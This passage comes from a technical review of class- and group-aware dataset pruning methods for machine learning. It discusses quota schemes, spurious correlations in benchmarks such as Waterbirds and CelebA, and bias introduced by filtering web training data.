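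At the highest pruning rate, DRoP can keep too few images from the easy classes. Pukowski and Osmani measured recalls of 95% for motorcycles and 51% for boys with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With an average error of 22% and a tenth of the data kept, quotas based on those recalls would be about 11 images of motorcycles and 111 of boys. A class that was easy to learn from 500 images may be very hard to learn from 11, and DRoP never revises its quotas.

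DRoP's zeros on ImageNet could come from classes on which the query model made no mistakes in validation, because DRoP would delete those classes entirely. The pretrained DINOv2 features are good enough for a classifier to get many classes almost entirely right. This would also explain why average accuracy fell by 12.7 points when half of the data was removed but by only 1.6 points more when 90% was removed, since deleting about 130 easy classes would lower it by roughly 13 points at any pruning rate. In the original ImageNet experiments, the query model was a ResNet-50 after a tenth of its training, which would make more mistakes and so leave fewer classes at zero. This is a guess, and the zeros for CCS, TDDS and UCB must have other causes.

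RCAP's 24% on ImageNet is better than the 20.7% from training on the full data, but the difference is less than two of 50 test images. RS2, which redraws the data at random without quotas, reached 22.7%, so redrawing probably explains most of RCAP's advantage over DRoP on ImageNet. RCAP's advantage over RS2 is clearer under heavy pruning. With 90% of iNaturalist removed, RCAP's worst group had 68.5% accuracy, against 3.4% or less for RS2. DRoP, which uses quotas but doesn't redraw the data, reached 65.1%, which is strong evidence that quotas protect rare classes. On CelebA with half of the data removed, both methods with quotas did better than training on the full data, on the rarer-class problem and on average.

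### Quotas from difficulty scores

NUCS (Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection), from Zhang and colleagues, replaces class error with the average EL2N score $S_k$ of the class's training examples. The class density is

$$d_k = d\,\frac{S_k N}{\sum_i S_i N_i}$$

If the three classes had average scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, they would keep 250, 375 and 875 examples at 50% density. The method needs no held-out labels, and a class with no classification errors still gets a quota because its EL2N scores are above zero.

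NUCS sorts each class from easy to hard and keeps a continuous window of the ranking, rather than choosing examples at random. All the windows end at the same percentile, and harder classes have wider windows. To choose the percentile, NUCS fits a quick linear classifier to the features of each candidate subset and selects the subset whose classifier does best on the whole training set. This avoids training the full network for every candidate.

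Zhang and colleagues justify the quotas with a two-class proof, but it does not support them. As in the analysis behind DRoP, each class is normally distributed and a threshold $t$ separates them. The proof assumes that the accuracy of a class is proportional to the share of it that is kept. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the shares and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the error rates at the threshold, the quantity to maximise is proportional to

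$$f_0\,\big(1-e_0(t)\big) + f_1\,\big(1-e_1(t)\big), \qquad f_0 + f_1 = 2f$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $t$ and $f_0$ to zero gives $f_0/f_1 = \sigma_0/\sigma_1$, so the class with the larger standard deviation should keep more. But in the proof that class is the easier one, so the harder class would get the smaller share, which is the opposite of the intended result. DRoP's analysis reaches the same ratio without the contradiction because the more spread-out class is the harder one in that analysis.

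The proof would still fail if the label were corrected, because its solution is a saddle point, not a maximum. At any fixed threshold, the expression is linear in $f_0$, so it is highest at one end of the range of $f_0$. If no more than half of the data is kept, the best choice is to keep examples from only one class and always predict that class. The two classes have equal errors at the saddle point, which is useful for worst-class accuracy, but the proof's stated aim is to maximise average accuracy.

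The evidence for NUCS is therefore experimental, and the experiments measured average accuracy. On 500,000 nature photographs in 10,000 classes, ViT-Large reached 46.5% accuracy after NUCS removed 80% of the images, compared with 36.8% after random removal and 54.3% with the full data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DRoP may sacrifice overall accuracy, but they did not include it in their comparison. They also did not test random selection with NUCS quotas, so the results do not show how much the windows contribute.

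UNSEEN, from Xu and colleagues, gives hard classes larger shares without setting quotas. It scores each example with models that have not trained on it, which ranks hard classes higher, and keeps the examples with the highest loss across the whole dataset. After choosing most of the subset this way, UNSEEN trains another model on the chosen examples and uses it to select the rest, which equal 10% of the original dataset.

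As the pruning rate rose, accuracy varied much less between classes with UNSEEN than when the same score was computed with models that had trained on the examples. With 70% of CIFAR-100 removed, UNSEEN's average accuracy was 68.5%, against 66.3% for random pruning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reducing the differences between classes improves overall performance. The experiment does not establish this, because UNSEEN also changes which examples remain within each class.

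A more direct test of the scoring compares two sets of four models, each trained on a quarter of the data. With 70% of CIFAR-100 removed, accuracy was 65.1% when the models scored their own training images and 67.9% when they scored the other images. However, another table in the paper lists the second result as 62.2%, which would make scoring unseen images worse. At lower pruning rates, the figures in the two tables match, and scoring unseen images is better.

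The same idea could reduce DRoP's need for held-out labels. If four models each train on a different quarter of the data, then for any training image, three of the models can classify it without having seen it. CIFAR-100 would then provide 500 images per class instead of 50 for measuring class error, although the four models would make more mistakes than the usual query model because they train on less data.

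### When a high error is misleading

All of these methods assume that a class with a high error or loss needs more examples, but wrong labels can also raise a class's error or loss. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of a class, but 30% of the images labelled as that class belong to other classes. If the model assigns nearly all of those images to their true classes, its measured accuracy on the class is about 63%, so its measured error is 37% instead of 10%. Before rescaling, DRoP would then give the class nearly four times the quota it should. Choosing examples at random within the class would keep the same proportion of wrong labels, so the larger quota would also bring more of them into the training set.

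UNSEEN could be even more vulnerable to mislabelled images. A model that has never trained on a mislabelled image is unlikely to predict its wrong label, so the image gets a high loss and UNSEEN keeps it. RCAP's clipping only reduces this risk, because a clipped example still has the highest possible chance of selection in its class.

Deleting images whose labels look wrong before setting the quotas might help. The method in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* multiplies an example's difficulty by the instability of its prediction early in training, then deletes the lowest-scoring examples first. Mislabelled images tend to score low because the network has not yet begun to learn them, so their predictions hardly change. With 20% of CIFAR-100's labels wrong, nearly all of the first 10% of images it deleted were mislabelled.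 Models trained on the pruned data did better than models trained on the full dataset, even with 70% of the images removed.

But, like Dynamic Uncertainty, such cleaning could also delete a class that the network has not yet learned, and the quotas are meant to protect such classes. Checking a sample of labels by hand in the classes with the largest quotas would be safer, and would take little work when only a few classes have unusually large ones.

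Some classes also have errors that more data cannot fix, for example because two classes look identical in small photographs. DRoP would keep giving such a class a large share at the expense of classes that could still improve. The ideal quota depends on how much one more example would reduce the error, which the current error indicates only roughly. Training the query model on two random subsets of different sizes would give a better estimate, since it would show which classes improve with more data.

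### Whether to aim for the worst class

A model with accuracies of 80%, 75% and 60% on three classes has the same worst-class accuracy as one with 62%, 62% and 60%, although the first is clearly better.

The harmonic mean is a possible compromise. For $K$ classes with accuracies $r_k$, it is

$$\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/r_k}$$

The harmonic mean of the class accuracies depends on every class, but a low accuracy pulls it down strongly. For the original accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50%, it is 68.8%. It is 70.6% for the first model and 61.3% for the second. The first model therefore has a higher harmonic mean than the original, although its ordinary average is lower (71.7% against 73.3%).

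*An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) compares the harmonic mean and the lowest class accuracy as measures for controlling which parts of a network to remove in weight pruning. They worked almost equally well with two classes, but the harmonic mean gave better and more stable results with more classes. Data pruning could behave differently, though the lowest class accuracy is noisy there too.

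The right measure also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a rare disease is much worse than a false alarm, a large loss of average accuracy may be acceptable. If every false alarm leads to an invasive test, the lower precision that Pukowski and Osmani observed in hard classes could outweigh the gain in recall. Where these harms are known, practitioners can weight mistakes by them when choosing between quotas, instead of considering only the lowest recall.

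## Groups inside classes and groups without labels

A class quota sets how many examples of a class remain after pruning, but not which kinds. Part of a class may be much harder for a model than the rest, and a quota for the whole class can leave that part with very few examples. Researchers call such a part a group, meaning the examples of one class that share another attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

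Waterbirds is the standard test. Its images combine photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. The background is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the label means. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background.

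| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 11.1% |

On data with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, a network that relied only on the background would classify 95% of each class correctly and misclassify every bird on the wrong background. Because DRoP sets quotas by class error, it would then keep the same fraction of each class. A larger quota for waterbirds would not help much either. Keeping 20% of the class instead of 10% would add about 111 images, but only five or six of them would show a waterbird on land.

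### Why hard images are often mismatched ones

Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a background is often simpler than a bird. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) separated the bird from the background in landbird images and recorded a network's outputs for each part during training. The outputs for the backgrounds settled much sooner than those for the birds.

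They also derive a condition for when this happens. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training images whose background matches the bird, and let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the background and the bird as signals. Early in training, the background dominates if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Each matching image pushes the network towards using the background and each mismatched image pushes it away, so the net push is proportional to $\alpha - (1-\alpha) = 2\alpha - 1$. In Waterbirds, $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. If half of the images were mismatched, the net push would be zero and no background would be strong enough.

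A two-class model that gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of $\log 2$. While the background dominates, the expected loss is below this value for matching images and above it for mismatched ones, however easy the bird is to recognise. Scores that rise with the loss, such as EL2N, therefore rank mismatched images as harder. The proof covers only an early period of training in a simplified network, so experiments are needed to test whether real scores behave this way.

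*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, by Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, reports the largest test, on eight image and two text datasets with known spurious features. Three of the five scores it uses come from training: EL2N, the forgetting count and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The other two measure an example's distance to the nearest cluster centre or to the class centre in a pretrained network's representation. The five selection rules keep the hardest examples, the easiest, those closest to the median score, a sample from 50 strata, or a random sample. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes in every subset as far as the data allowed, to separate the effect of groups from that of class size.

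Average precision measured how well each score found mismatched examples. It is calculated by ranking the examples from hardest to easiest, finding the fraction of mismatched examples in the ranking up to and including each mismatched example, and averaging these fractions. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of mismatched examples in the dataset.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Forgetting count | Distance to class centre |
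|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 23.9% | – |
| Urbancars-C (city and country cars, with a telltale object nearby) | 5.0% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| Metashift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 30.4% | 35.9% | 35.0% |

EL2N and entropy were clearly better than random on all five datasets in the main comparison. The distance scores were mostly close to random on the realistic datasets, though on Metashift the distance to the class centre performed almost as well as the forgetting count. The two families of scores were about equally informative on CelebA and two other datasets.

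A distance score depends on how unusual an image looks, and a waterbird on land may not look unusual. Fazla and Hashemi searched two networks' representations for pairs of similar Waterbirds images and found that the pairs mostly shared a background, even when the birds were very different. A waterbird on land would then lie among many other pictures of land, close to a cluster centre.

### How biased the remaining data is

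To measure the spurious correlation left after pruning, Dharmasiri and colleagues define a bias level. For class $y$ and spurious attribute $a$, it is

$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

In the full Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water but only 26% of all images are, so the level is 3.67. If the two classes were equal in size, half of all images would be on water and the level would be 1.9, even though the mix of backgrounds within each class would be the same. With two equal classes and two backgrounds, the level ranges from 1, where each background is equally common in both classes, to 2, where some background occurs in only one class.

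Selecting images by EL2N score can change the level considerably on this scale. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept 10% of Urbancars-C, the level was 1.54 for the hardest images, 1.92 for a random sample and 2.0 for the easiest. When they scored images by distance to the nearest cluster centre instead, the level stayed between 1.92 and 1.93 for every selection rule.

They conclude that distance scores are less likely to make a dataset more biased. Waterbirds is a partial exception. With the same distance score and density, its bias level ranged from 1.89 to 2.00, compared with 1.87 for a random sample. These small differences matter because, with about 240 images per class, a level of 2.00 means that one of the mismatched groups has disappeared, while a random sample would include about 12 images of each.

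### When a less biased subset does not help

Dharmasiri and colleagues found that lower bias often made a model more accurate on the mismatched groups, as expected, but not reliably. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Civilcomments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of identity groups are the spurious feature. The CelebA task is again to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The method in the last column needs group labels to make the groups as equal in size as possible.

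| Dataset | Density | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Random, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10% | 40.5 (95.3) | 68.5 (96.7) | 29.1 (95.1) | 88.6 (95.6) |
| | 40% | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 30.2 (95.2) | 83.3 (97.7) |
| Metashift | 10% | 58.5 (88.4) | 11.4 (42.9) | 54.5 (84.7) | 81.7 (88.8) |
| | 40% | 73.8 (88.3) | 78.5 (90.6) | 58.6 (86.4) | 78.5 (87.2) |
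| Civilcomments | 10% | 77.9 (85.3) | 5.0 (10.0) | 34.8 (58.1) | 72.2 (80.3) |
| | 40% | 77.4 (88.8) | 63.0 (84.3) | 43.2 (68.1) | 72.0 (89.6) |
| CelebA | 10% | 75.6 (92.0) | 41.7 (90.1) | 70.2 (79.4) | 76.1 (92.0) |
| | 40% | 58.9 (93.4) | 38.3 (94.9) | 79.0 (88.0) | 71.1 (92.6) |

Waterbirds follows the expected pattern. At 10% density, average accuracy differs by less than two points across the four subsets, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 29% to 89%.

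Across all ten datasets, keeping the hardest examples always gave a lower bias level than random selection, yet it often gave lower worst-group accuracy:

| Density | Datasets where the hardest examples beat random | Datasets where equal groups beat random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2, and 1 tie | 10 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 |
| 40% | 6, and 1 tie | 7 |
| 60% | 5 | 6, and 1 tie |

Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend prioritising hard examples when the subset is large enough. The results support this only weakly, since even at 60% density, choosing the hardest examples did better on only half of the datasets. Making the groups equal in size is more dependable, especially at low density, where small groups still have enough examples to supply as many as the large ones.

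Some failures have little to do with groups. In Civilcomments, a model trained on the hardest 10% of comments has an average accuracy of 10%, so reversing all its answers would give 90%. This pruning may have kept mainly comments with the less likely label, as in Ayed and Hayou's logistic-regression example.

For an equal split between the classes in CelebA at 40% density, blond people would have to appear in 20% of the dataset's images, but they appear in only about 15%. Every selection rule therefore keeps all the blond images, and the rules differ only in which non-blond images they keep. The hardest of these probably show people with fairly light hair, and training on them would make the network less likely to predict "blond". The easiest probably show people with dark hair, and training on them would have the opposite effect. This would explain why keeping the easiest images raises worst-group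 accuracy to 79.0% while lowering the average to 88.0%.

The choice of examples within each group also matters. Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of images from each group of Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, which kept the bias level the same, then compared the hardest images with a random choice. The hardest images gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy. Random choice has the same advantage within groups as within classes. At very low densities, leaving out the hardest 3% of the dataset before selecting also helped in several cases where selecting the hardest examples had failed badly.

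Differences of a few points in these results mean little, because worst-group accuracy varied erratically for reasons other than the amount of data. On CelebA with random selection, it was 47.2% at 5% density, 75.6% at 10%, 58.9% at 40% and 73.3% at 60%.

### Quotas for groups

If every training image has a group label, a method can set quotas for groups as easily as for classes. Vysogorets and colleagues used DRoP to do this on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy improved considerably. Their results were about as good as those of several specialised methods that train on the full dataset. One of these, Just Train Twice, finds the examples a model gets wrong and then gives them more weight. However, DRoP had more information, because Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training images.

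The drop in average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. By convention, researchers weight Waterbirds groups by their share of the training set, so the two matching groups count for 95% of the average. Suppose one model has 97% accuracy on the matching groups and 60% on the mismatched ones, while another has 85% on all four. The first model has the higher average with training weights (95.2% to 85%), but the second does with test weights (85% to 78.5%), because the backgrounds are equally common in the test set.

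With the training weights, DRoP's average accuracy fell sharply at densities of 40% and below, because it had removed most of the images from the groups with the largest weights. When Vysogorets and colleagues instead measured the fraction of test images classified correctly, DRoP still performed well compared with the other pruning methods.

The Waterbirds figures from Hassan and colleagues are probably not comparable with any of these, because the groups in their "worst-group accuracy" seem to be the two bird classes. They describe the dataset only as 76.8% landbirds and 23.2% waterbirds, and RCAP sets quotas by class. After ordinary training on the full data, their worst group has 90.3% accuracy, while the worst of Fazla and Hashemi's four groups has 81.2%. However, Hassan and colleagues list both the worst and the average accuracy of UCB as exactly 50%, which fits neither two classes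 nor four groups. A model that gave every image the same label would have class accuracies of 0% and 100%.

If the groups in these results are classes, the accuracies with 90% of Waterbirds removed (91.2% for RCAP, 90.3% for CCS and 79.1% for DRoP) do not show how well any method handles mismatched backgrounds. RCAP's 91.2% on CelebA at the same pruning rate would likewise not show how well it handles blond men, who make up about 6% of the blond images in the training set. If the test set is similar, a model could reach 91.2% on the blond class by classifying 93.7% of the blond women correctly but only half of the blond men.

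### Finding the groups without labels

Group labels are expensive, and nobody can label a spurious feature that they have not noticed. Fazla and Hashemi avoid the need for them by scoring the spurious feature and the real one separately. On Waterbirds, their method works like this:

1. Train a first network to depend on the background as much as possible. After each epoch, give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, most of which have matching backgrounds.
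2. Freeze the first network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. Where the background already gives the right answer, the second network has little left to learn, so it learns mostly about the birds.
3. Average each image's loss over training, separately for each network. The first average measures how misleading the background is, and the second how hard the bird is.
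4. Divide the images into two clusters by the first network's losses. Draw at random from the high-loss cluster until it is empty or the subset is full.
5. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster with the images whose birds are easiest. At low densities, sample across all levels of bird difficulty instead.

The table gives worst-group accuracy at 10% density, with average accuracy in brackets. In the coloured digits, each digit usually has its own colour. Urbancars-B has the same kinds of car as Urbancars-C, but its spurious feature is the background.

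| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Metashift | Urbancars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 81.2 (98.0) | 56.6 (76.0) | 73.2 (87.3) | 66.0 (83.3) |
| Random | 62.2 (96.7) | 1.8 (24.8) | 66.0 (81.8) | 51.1 (76.1) |
| Hardest by EL2N | 88.1 (89.5) | 52.7 (76.6) | 35.2 (59.6) | 28.5 (56.6) |
| Random, equal groups | 92.7 (93.7) | 71.7 (87.6) | 70.1 (81.1) | 84.0 (86.6) |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9 (92.8) | 83.4 (91.8) | 79.4 (85.0) | 84.3 (86.9) |

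Without group labels, the method matched or beat random selection with equal groups on three datasets and came within a point of it on Waterbirds. It also had higher worst-group accuracy than training on the full data on all four datasets. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Waterbirds and 2.3 on Metashift, but rose on the other two datasets.

The method should work best when the spurious feature is common and easy to learn, as it is in these datasets. Wrong labels could be a problem, because mislabelled images would also tend to have a high loss in the first network, and the method selects from the high-loss cluster first.

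Results for EL2N depend heavily on the training procedure. On Urbancars-B at 10% density, Dharmasiri and colleagues found that training on the hardest images gave better worst-group accuracy than training on random ones (44.4% against 32.4%). Fazla and Hashemi found the reverse, with 28.5% for the hardest images and 51.1% for random ones.

### Removing hard images to weaken a spurious correlation

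Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that drop-hardest selection can weaken a spurious correlation, although it should strengthen one if the mismatched images are the hard ones. They drew a line through 100 training images of one CIFAR-10 class (2% of the class) and the same line through every test image of another class. The network misclassified nearly all of the marked test images as the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class, and almost none when they were the easiest.

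The likely reason is that the network can classify an easy image by its real content and soon stops using the line. In a hard image, the line may be the most useful feature, so the network keeps relying on it.

Mulchandani and Kim found a similar effect when they trained networks to classify gender in CelebA. In their training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and the networks often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on those women, but removing up to 97% of these images, starting with the easiest, did not.

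Whether to drop the hardest images therefore depends on how strong the spurious feature is. When the feature is weak, the images that contain it are spread evenly across the difficulty ranking. Deleting the hardest images of every class then removes the most harmful ones, even if nobody knows which images contain the feature. When the feature is strong, as with the Waterbirds backgrounds, the images that contain it become easy, and the hardest images are mostly the mismatched ones that the model needs.

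For Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove the hardest images only from the matching groups, and they made the two classes equal in size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, a language task where words such as "no" and "never" are the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%. Removing examples at random from the matching groups would also have reduced the imbalance, so the choice of hard examples may account for only part of these gains.

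Without group labels, someone pruning a new dataset may not know which case applies and could delete the examples that need protection. Labelling the suspected feature in a few hundred images would show whether images with that feature are mostly easy or spread across the ranking.

### Pruning for fairness between protected groups

Editing a sentence can sometimes change a person's group and leave everything else the same. Counterfactual data augmentation uses such edits to reduce gender bias. It adds a copy of every training sentence with the gender reversed, so that "he" becomes "she" and "king" becomes "queen", and gives the copy the same label. This doubles the dataset, and many of the copies may be useless.

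Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, proposed a score for choosing which copies to keep. If $f(s)$ is the model's output for a sentence $s$ and $s'$ is the sentence with the gender reversed, the gender equity score is

$$\mathrm{GE}(s) = \big\|f(s) - f(s')\big\|_2$$

The score resembles EL2N, but it compares two predictions rather than a prediction and the label. It is zero for a sentence without gendered words. A high score means that changing the gender changes the prediction, so training on the copy can help correct that dependence. Zayed and colleagues calculated the scores after one epoch, kept the highest-scoring copies and a random subset of the original sentences, and searched for the proportions of each that gave the fairest model.

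They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa to detect sexist or toxic text in three datasets. One of their fairness measures was demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference between the rates at which the model flags sentences before and after the gender is reversed. Their method was fairer than full augmentation on all three datasets and used at most half of the augmented data, so its training set was no larger than the original dataset. AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one) fell by no more than 3% compared with the original models.

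Demographic parity does not measure accuracy. A model that flagged nothing would have a perfect parity score, so readers need to consider that score together with AUC. The method also requires a reliable way to reverse the attribute. Reversing gendered words is fairly easy, but dialect and the background of a photograph have no equally simple substitution.

### Filters for web data

Filters that remove unwanted material from web data can change the balance between groups in the same way as a difficulty cutoff, because each filter applies one threshold to every item's score.

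*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures collected to train its image generator. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, but they reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased. The company had set the thresholds to catch nearly all unwanted images, so most of the removed images were acceptable.

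The ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by only about 9%, but the effect on some generated images seemed much larger. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and one trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI corrected the shift by reweighting. It trained a small classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, then multiplied each remaining image's training loss by

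$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. This correction, like any reweighting, works only if enough similar images remain.

OpenAI made the filters less selective for DALL·E 3, the next version of the generator. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.
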